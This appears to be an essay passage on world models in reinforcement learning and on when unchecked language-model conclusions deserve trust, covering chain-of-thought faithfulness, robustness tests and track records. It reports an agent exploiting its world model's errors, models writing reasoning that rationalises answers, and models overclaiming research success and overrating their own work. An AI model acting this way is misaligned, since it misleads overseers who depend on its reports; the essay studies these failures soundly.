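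Without imagined steps, the program learned only one more step of the route on each trip through the maze, working back from the goal. With 100 imagined steps for every real one, it had worked out much of the route by the middle of the second trip, and it generally found the best route by the fourth. It used the imagined steps to work out what the facts it already had implied for each square, without learning any new facts about the maze, much as the driver did by connecting Wednesday with the car park.

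Sutton also changed the maze after the programs had learned it. When he blocked the short route and opened a longer one, the original program earned almost no further rewards, while two newer versions found the detour after about 800 steps. When he opened a shortcut and left the old route in place, the only version that found the shortcut was one that gave itself a bonus for taking actions it hadn't tried for a long time. The others kept following the old route, so their models stayed out of date.

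If an agent's world model makes part of the environment look worse than it is, the agent may never go there and discover the error. If the model makes that part look better than it is, an agent acting in the real environment soon tries it and discovers the error, but an agent that practices only in the model doesn't get this correction.

### Monsters that never shoot

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent in an imagined version of a scene from the video game Doom, in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs. The agent's score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. They recorded 10,000 games in which an agent moved at random, and used the recordings to train neural networks to predict the next frame, in compressed form, and whether the agent would die. They then trained a controller, with only 1,088 adjustable numbers, on these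 predictions instead of the actual game.

In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that kept the monsters from shooting at all in some games. If a fireball began to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. These movements don't work in the real game. The world model only approximated that game, and training rewarded only survival, so the agent was rewarded for any movement that caused the model to make a mistake in its favor.

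Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by adding randomness. Their model predicted a range of possible next frames and chose one by chance, and a setting called temperature controlled how much the choices varied. They trained an agent at each of five temperatures and then tested it in the real game:

| Temperature | Average score in the imagined game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
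| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moves at random averages 210 in the real game, so practice at the two lowest temperatures didn't help. At 0.10, the imagined monsters never shot, whatever the agent did, so it had nothing to dodge. At higher temperatures, the agent couldn't rely on any particular mistake in the imagined game happening again, so it had to find ways of moving that worked in many versions of the game. But too much randomness made the game too hard to learn from.

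The agent with the highest imagined score did worst in the real game, so Ha and Schmidhuber could tell that 1.15 was the best setting only by testing the agents there. But the agent trained at that setting survived about five times as long as a random player, even though it had learned only from recordings of random play.

### Diamonds from recordings

Later researchers moved on to Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools in a large, randomly generated world. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced Dreamer 3, the first program to collect diamonds without human data or a specially designed series of lessons. It practiced in imagination, but it needed up to 100 million steps in the real game to keep improving its world model.

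Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned without playing the game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, including their mouse movements and key presses. It first learned to predict the next frame from earlier frames and actions. Next, it learned to imitate the players and to predict when they would complete a task, such as making a pickaxe. Finally, it started from moments in the recordings, imagined what would follow from its own actions, and reinforced the actions that led to more predicted reward than it had estimated beforehand.

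In tests, Dreamer 4 played 1,000 hour-long games, with a fixed series of prompts guiding it from task to task. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of the games, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. A version that had the same world model but only imitated the players did worse, and imagined practice helped most with the hardest items. This comparison is better evidence of learning from imagined practice than the diamonds are, because both versions learned from the same recordings.

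In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026), Ryu, Chen and colleagues raised the record for learning from recordings to 5.5%, only about seven successes in 128 games, using about 3,000 hours of play. Their system, Mirror, generates a video of what a skilled player would see next, and a second network works out which actions would produce it. Mirror doesn't practice in imagination. Each new plan starts from the actual screen, so mistakes in one plan don't carry over to the next. Mirror also builds on a large video model that had already learned from other footage, so the recordings weren't its only advantage.

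*Physical AI* (2026) explains why planning in imagination has different risks from practicing in it. A planner uses a prediction to choose its next action, whereas an agent that practices in imagination builds the world model's errors into its policy, the rule it uses to choose all its actions.

Imagined practice works well for robots, which can't easily attempt a real task thousands of times. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), training with feedback from a world model raised a robot's average success on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. *WEVO* (2026) reports 75% success on three tasks after 480 imagined attempts, compared with 48% for a robot that learned directly from the same real data. Practice in a hand-built simulator made the robot worse, perhaps because it learned to exploit differences between simulated and real images.

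### Why small errors grow

In an imagined sequence, each prediction starts from the previous prediction, so an early error affects everything that follows. Suppose a world model predicts the path of a ball that rolls along the top of a rounded ridge. Each prediction adds a sideways error of 1 millimeter. The ridge also gets steeper away from the middle, so any error the model has already made grows by 10% at each step. After n steps, the error in millimeters is:

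1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1ⁿ⁻¹ = (1.1ⁿ − 1) / 0.1

The total error is 16 millimeters after ten steps but almost 1.2 meters after fifty. If the ball rolled along the bottom of a valley instead, and existing errors shrank by 10% at each step, the total would never exceed 10 millimeters. So the same single-step accuracy can be good enough in one environment and useless in another.

Errors in predicted rewards add up too. Timor and colleagues prove that if each reward is wrong by at most ε, the total is wrong by at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step can change the total by as much as 1. Random errors average out over many imagined sequences, but a consistent bias doesn't.

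Training makes this worse because it favors whatever the simulator overrates. Suppose a simulator is right about 99% of plans but shows the other 1% as spectacular successes, better than any real success. Someone who tries one plan has a 1% chance of being fooled. An agent that tries 100 independent plans and keeps the one with the highest score has this chance of being fooled:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

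An AI that compares 1,000 plans is almost certain to be misled by errors in its world model. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) calls this model exploitation. *WoVR* (2026) describes how it happens in robot training. Errors early in a long sequence can make the world model show success where the real attempt would have failed, and the robot then learns to aim for that false success.

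Unfamiliar situations are especially risky. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model on 200 simulated tasks and found that its errors were concentrated in situations its training data rarely covered. Shown a new maze, for example, it might put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. The picture would still look normal. As an agent improves, it will do things that nobody did in the recordings, so it will often enter situations that the training data rarely covered.

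### Keeping imagination close to experience

One remedy is to keep imagined sequences short and start them from real situations. In the ridge example, five sequences of ten steps, each starting from a recorded position, would keep the error to 16 millimeters. *WoVR* starts its sequences near critical moments, such as when the robot makes contact with an object, so that the model doesn't have to predict everything leading up to them. But a short sequence may end before any reward arrives, so Dreamer 4 also learns to estimate later rewards, and those estimates can also be wrong.

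Another remedy is to penalize the agent where the model is likely to be wrong. Hansen and Wang tested three warning signs, including how much repeated predictions of the same moment differ, which is the idea behind semantic entropy. All three correlated strongly with the actual errors, at a magnitude of about 0.8. *HaWMPO* (2026) penalizes the parts of an imagined sequence that contain severe errors. Dreamer 4 uses a simpler penalty for straying too far from the behavior it learned from people. These penalties make it harder for the agent to exploit the model's errors, but *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* cautions that staying where the model has enough data doesn't by itself show that the agent will do better in reality.

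The most dependable remedy is to collect more real data. Ha and Schmidhuber proposed that, for harder tasks, an agent should repeatedly act in the real environment, improve its world model and practice inside it. Real data can be especially useful when the agent collects it where its model is weak. Hansen and Wang used one of their warning signs to choose what to explore in ten unfamiliar tasks. After 50 real attempts per task, the average score rose from 0.276 to 0.325, close to the 0.362 they got with recordings of experts. In *WorldSample* (2026), robots that combined real and generated experience succeeded 82% of the time on average, compared with 56% for an established method that used only real experience. But an agent that returns to the real environment gets new data, so it is no longer learning by thinking alone.

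### New skill from old experience

The Doom agent shows that simulation can produce a new skill without new observations. All its information about Doom came from recordings of random play, except for the choice of temperature, which depended on tests in the real game.

It is hard to describe the agent as carrying out an argument. Its knowledge of the game was spread over about six million numbers in its prediction networks, and its conclusion was a way of moving, like that of the people who tilted the imaginary cups correctly. But as Norton pointed out about mental models, we can trust the result only as far as the simulation matches the world. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) supports this by comparing two world models, using the same initial policy and the same amount of practice. Robots that practiced in the model that followed their actions more accurately had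 success rates 12 to 24 percentage points higher on four real tasks. On two of those tasks, practice in the other model didn't help or made the robot worse.

These agents also show that searching an imagined world for a particular result can produce plans that depend on its faults, a danger that is easy to miss in a single thought experiment. A person who imagines a scene once, without seeking a particular result, will run into its faults only by chance. But someone who keeps adjusting an imagined machine until it works is searching as the Doom agent did, and may end up with a design that works only because the scene leaves something out, as Szilard's engine left out the jiggling of its partition. In the faulty simulator example, an apparent success is much more likely to be false if the plan is the best of 100 than if it is the only one tried.

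## When should a conclusion that nobody has checked be trusted?

If an agent has practiced in a faulty imagined world, running the agent in the real world reveals the faults. Many of a language model's conclusions never get such a test. Nobody can quickly check a forecast for 2060, a moral argument or advice about which research project to pursue. A reader can still examine the model's reasoning and consider how often the model has been right before. The four conditions for a reliable thought experiment (true premises, inspectable steps, robustness and an independent check) also apply here, but some are much harder than others to establish for a model.

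A reader can look up the premises that a model writes down, such as the year a bridge opened. Unwritten premises are more dangerous. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes one from a study in which the research group Epoch AI gave models its own staff's work. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. It assumed, without saying so, that a model that gives no answer can't find one. Szilard made a similar mistake about his partition. In both cases, a reader would have to ask about the apparatus to discover the mistake.

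### Is the written reasoning the real reasoning?

The steps a language model writes down may not be the ones that produced its answer, so writing them down may not satisfy the condition of inspectable steps. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful to the extent that it reflects the computation behind the answer.

Many chains of thought are not very faithful to how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews research in which reordering the options in multiple-choice questions lowered models' accuracy by up to 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the order and instead justified whichever option the model had picked. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a study in which Anthropic traced the computations inside an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases, the model made up a plausible chain of reasoning to support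 a given answer, and a reader could not have detected this from the text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research showing that models often keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

An omission doesn't always mean the reasoning is unfaithful, though. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that a model may omit an influence because it had too little room to write, so its account is incomplete but not false.

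Another way to test a chain of thought is to damage it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. For example, they might change a 2 to a 7, or insert a confident statement that a wrong option was correct. If the model still reached the right answer, the altered step hadn't determined it. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google:

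| Type of question | Share answered correctly at first | Share of tests that ended in a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Academic knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The model mostly ignored false steps on easy questions but often followed them on hard ones. The three rows aren't quite comparable, because Jia and Mu altered numbers and operations in the school mathematics and sentences in the other two. So they also tried each kind of alteration on the other kind of question, and found that difficulty mattered far more than the kind of alteration. Altered sentences led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of the tests on school mathematics, while altered numbers did so in 64.5% of the tests on a harder kind of arithmetic.

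It is less clear whether the model noticed the false step when it recovered. Jia and Mu had another model sort the recoveries into silent ones and explicit corrections. It classified from 4% to 89% as silent, depending on how they worded its instructions. The study also covered only three small models, and one trained specifically to reason followed false steps less often. But other research reviewed in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) also found that models rely on their written reasoning when a task is too hard to solve without it.

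Jia and Mu consider this a problem for anyone who monitors models by reading their reasoning. On easy questions the text may reveal little about where the answer came from, and on hard ones a false step may spoil the answer before anyone can intervene. A reader who has time to check a finished argument is better off, because careful reading is most useful on hard questions, where a mistake in the text is most likely to affect the answer.

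### What a good argument can do

Norton distinguishes justifying a conclusion from discovering it. A good argument justifies its conclusion however anyone first reached it. Mathematicians often publish proofs that omit the guesses and false starts that led to them. Likewise, if a model guesses a theorem and then writes a valid proof, the proof is as good as if the model had found the theorem by following the proof's steps.

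If the argument is flawed or missing, the reader has much less evidence for the conclusion. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* reports that models sometimes reach correct answers despite errors in their written steps, which suggests that they relied on computation that isn't in the text. A reader who accepts such an answer is trusting that computation, and the main evidence that it is reliable is the model's track record on similar questions.

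An argument from evidence can mislead even when everything it says is true, because new facts can weaken it in a way they can't weaken a valid proof. Suppose a patient who badly wants a treatment to work asks a model about it. The model leans toward yes because of how the patient phrased the question, then describes five favorable trials and leaves out seven unfavorable ones. A reader who checks every line will find nothing wrong. How the model reached its conclusion matters because it affected which evidence the model presented. The reader could get some protection by asking for the strongest case against the treatment or by searching for trials separately.

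### Changing what shouldn't matter

A model's conclusions are easier to test for robustness than a colleague's, because a model starts a new conversation without its previous answer. A user can reorder the options, change the names or reword the question, and see whether the conclusion changes.

*Position* (2026), a paper about making language models more consistent, describes a test that also bears on faithfulness. The tester changes the factors that the model described as decisive in its chain of thought and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. Suppose a model rejects a job applicant and gives the lack of a driving license as the decisive factor. If the model still rejects the applicant after the tester adds a license, the lack of one wasn't decisive. If the model accepts the applicant when the tester changes only the name, its decision depended on something irrelevant.

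A model that passes such tests may still be consistently wrong, like the models in Ou's experiment that kept writing about the planted topic. Whether to trust a conclusion therefore also depends on what could have caught an error, and if nobody else has looked at the conclusion, only the model itself could have.

### Four differences between models and people

Han and colleagues argue that four differences between models and people explain the failures of models that learn by thinking. Their paper is theoretical and relies mostly on studies of models from 2022 to 2024, so each difference is worth testing against other evidence.

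A model that reviews its own answer uses the same weights that produced it, so Han and colleagues expect the review to share the answer's blind spots. They argue that people have monitoring processes that are at least partly separate. But one set of weights can also contain partly separate skills. Chen and colleagues found that training a small model to judge solutions improved its judgment much more than training it to solve problems did. Han and colleagues also predict, more precisely, that self-correction will help only as far as a model's critique can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. This prediction seems more useful because researchers can measure how well a critique does that.

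People share the fault. In a 1977 paper that Han and colleagues cite, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none gave position as a reason. Models do something very similar when someone reorders the options. In 2016, Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues had people explain their answers to reasoning problems, then showed them some of their own arguments as if another person had written them. More than half of those who didn't notice the trick rejected their own argument. People can evidently find faults in their own reasoning, but they look harder when they think it is someone else's.

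A model can also run in a closed loop, in which its outputs become its inputs, whereas perception and other people keep correcting human beliefs. This helps explain why models trained on their own majority answers eventually collapse. But whether the loop is closed depends on how people set up the system, since an agent that runs programs or looks things up gets input from outside the model. People's beliefs can also go uncorrected when experience doesn't test them. The assumption that a finite space must have an edge lasted more than two thousand years, even though philosophers argued with one another throughout.

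The third difference Han and colleagues describe is that language models simulate events in words, while human imagination draws on perception and movement. They predict that a model will do worse on a physical problem than on an abstract one with the same logical structure, and that repeated attempts won't close the gap. Systems such as Dreamer 4, which learn from video and actions, don't have this limitation in the same form. People don't always benefit from bodily experience, either. Most of those who imagined the tilted cups gave the wrong answer until they acted out the movement.

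Taking the most common of 40 answers requires about 40 times as much computation as producing one, whereas human thinking has adapted to limited time and energy. The extra computation doesn't make the conclusion less reliable, although it can tempt users to skip a check. Models have an advantage over people in making repeated attempts, because they can start each attempt without remembering the earlier ones.

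So the four differences are mostly matters of degree. Han and colleagues conclude that learning by thinking, in both people and machines, is reliable only while it stays connected to signals from outside the thinker. This is too strong if the signals must arrive during the reasoning, since a person or a model can work out a short proof without any. But if signals received years earlier also count, almost every thinker meets the condition, so we can't use it to decide which conclusions to trust.

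### How far does a track record carry?

A track record shows how reliable a model is on a certain kind of question, but every question belongs to many kinds. A question about whether to break a promise is a question in English, a request for an argument and a question about ethics, and a model may be right at a different rate on each. Philosophers call this the generality problem, one of the main objections to reliabilism. It is also a practical problem, because a model has a record only on questions that somebody can check. Developers train models on many of the same kinds of questions, so the record probably overstates how reliable the model is on questions that nobody can check.

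Epoch AI has tested models on less tidy problems, using work tasks and the standards it applies to its employees. In the October round, the leading models met 65% of those standards and did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November round reached the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, which was 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two have about the same score on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a reader couldn't have predicted this difference from benchmark scores alone.

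Hong found that on research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Epoch could discover this because its staff graded the work by hand. If no person can grade an answer, a model's approval of its own work would be very weak evidence that the answer is good.

Other studies of research also suggest that AI's success at one part of it doesn't guarantee success at another. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, and they warn in the subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise". In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political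 scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Research judgment isn't beyond AI, however, since Hall and Myers also mention a broader analysis in which AI already chooses experiments better than human experts do.

How developers train models may be part of the reason. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* points out that some training methods reward each correct step of reasoning but don't reward models for trying and discarding alternatives, admitting uncertainty or reframing the problem. Those habits matter most when nobody has defined the question.

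The outcomes of long-range forecasts arrive too late to help us decide whether to trust them. If a model made 100 forecasts for the following month with 90% confidence, and about 90 came true, we have good evidence about its one-month forecasts but none about its forecasts for 2060. Even 100 completed forecasts for the same distant year would be weaker evidence than 100 independent ones, because a single war or invention could make most of them wrong at once.

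In philosophy and ethics, a record in mathematics supports one part of an argument but not the rest. Suppose a philosophical argument has three premises, each with an 80% chance of being true, and four steps, each with a 99% chance of being valid. If these chances are independent, the chance that the whole argument is sound is:

0.8³ × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.49

A model ten times less likely to make an invalid step would raise this only to 0.51. Better reasoning helps little when the doubt is about the premises. If the argument failed, the conclusion could still be true, but the argument would give no reason to believe it. Nobody can compile a record of how often a model is right about moral premises, as they can for arithmetic, because people disagree about the answers, and some philosophers doubt that there are any correct ones. We can measure how often a model agrees with most people, but most people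 have sometimes been wrong about morality.

### Can a machine know?

Reliabilists hold that a model knows the answers to a certain kind of question if it reliably gets them right, even if it can't explain them. Similarly, we say that someone knows a friend's face even if they can't describe it. But reliabilists can't say whether a model knows something until they decide which questions count as the same kind, which is known as the generality problem.

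Other philosophers hold that knowledge also requires reasons that the knower can grasp. In 1980, Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against having such a power. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York. BonJour thought that Norman doesn't know this, because from Norman's own point of view the belief is an accident. A model that gives a correct answer without any usable reason is in a similar position.

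How demanding this view is depends on what counts as having a reason. If the reasons must be what produced the belief, the faithfulness studies show that models often don't meet the requirement, but neither did the shoppers in the stocking study. If the knower only has to give good reasons and defend them against objections, models can sometimes do that.

Knowledge also requires beliefs that fit together well enough to count as beliefs. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson argued that suitably trained language models can have such beliefs. They trained small models on an artificial language that describes the order of 200 objects. At first the models contradicted themselves, for instance by putting A before B and B before C, but not A before C. After training on text they had generated, they became more consistent and could adjust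 related beliefs when given new evidence. But consistent beliefs can still be false. If we reversed the order of every pair of objects, the beliefs would be just as consistent, but the true ones would become false and vice versa.

The philosopher L. A. Paul proposes a separate concept of knowledge for language models. We would then not have to judge models by a standard that philosophers developed for people, but it would be harder to say whether a person and a model that give the same correct answer have achieved the same thing. Whichever concept we use, a user who wants to rely on an answer still has to find out how likely it is to be true.

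### Three claims from one model

Suppose a model makes three claims that nobody has checked: a small mathematical lemma, the birth year of an obscure engraver and a conclusion about a promise.

The lemma is that the product of any four consecutive whole numbers is one less than a perfect square. The model gives this proof. Call the first number n, and let m be n(n + 3), the product of the first and last. The product of the middle two, (n + 1)(n + 2), is then m + 2, so the product of all four is:

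m(m + 2) = (m + 1)² − 1

Anyone who remembers school algebra can follow this, and then neither the model's record nor how it actually found the lemma matters. The lemma would deserve much less trust if the model offered only examples. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but at 40 it gives 1681, which is 41². A long proof that relies on phrases such as "it is easy to see" would also deserve less trust until someone filled the gaps or a proof checker accepted it.

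The model's second claim is that the engraver was born in 1851. A longer chain of thought can't establish this, but the model's track record on similar dates can help. Suppose it gets 60 out of 100 such dates right. In repeated conversations it gives the same date every time for 54 of those 60, but also for 8 of the 40 that it gets wrong. Of the 62 dates that it repeats consistently, the share that are right is:

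54/62 ≈ 87%

If the model keeps answering 1851, the reader can raise the estimate from 60% to 87%. If its answers vary, the estimate should fall to 6/38, or about 16%. If anything important depends on the date, the reader should look it up in a parish register.

The third claim concerns a woman who promised her dying father that she would burn his letters. The model concludes that she should keep them, because historians would benefit and nobody alive would be harmed. The reader can first test whether the answer changes only when it should. It shouldn't change if the father becomes a mother, or if the user mentions wanting to burn the letters. It should change, or at least become less certain, if the letters would humiliate a living sister, since one of the model's reasons was that nobody alive would be harmed. The reader should trust the answer much less if it fails any of these tests, but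 only a little more if it passes them all, because a mistaken moral view can be perfectly consistent.

Most of the doubt is about an unwritten premise, that a promise to someone who has died no longer binds us if breaking it would do more good than harm. The reader can test this premise on other cases. It would seem to let a family ignore a dead man's wish for a plain funeral if the guests would enjoy a lavish one. A reader who finds that unacceptable has a reason to reject or at least narrow the premise. People who disagree about morality may think of cases that didn't occur to the reader and aren't in the model's output. A premise that holds up in all these cases gives the reader their own reason to accept the conclusion. The model's success with lemmas and dates is not a reason to accept the conclusion if the premise fails.
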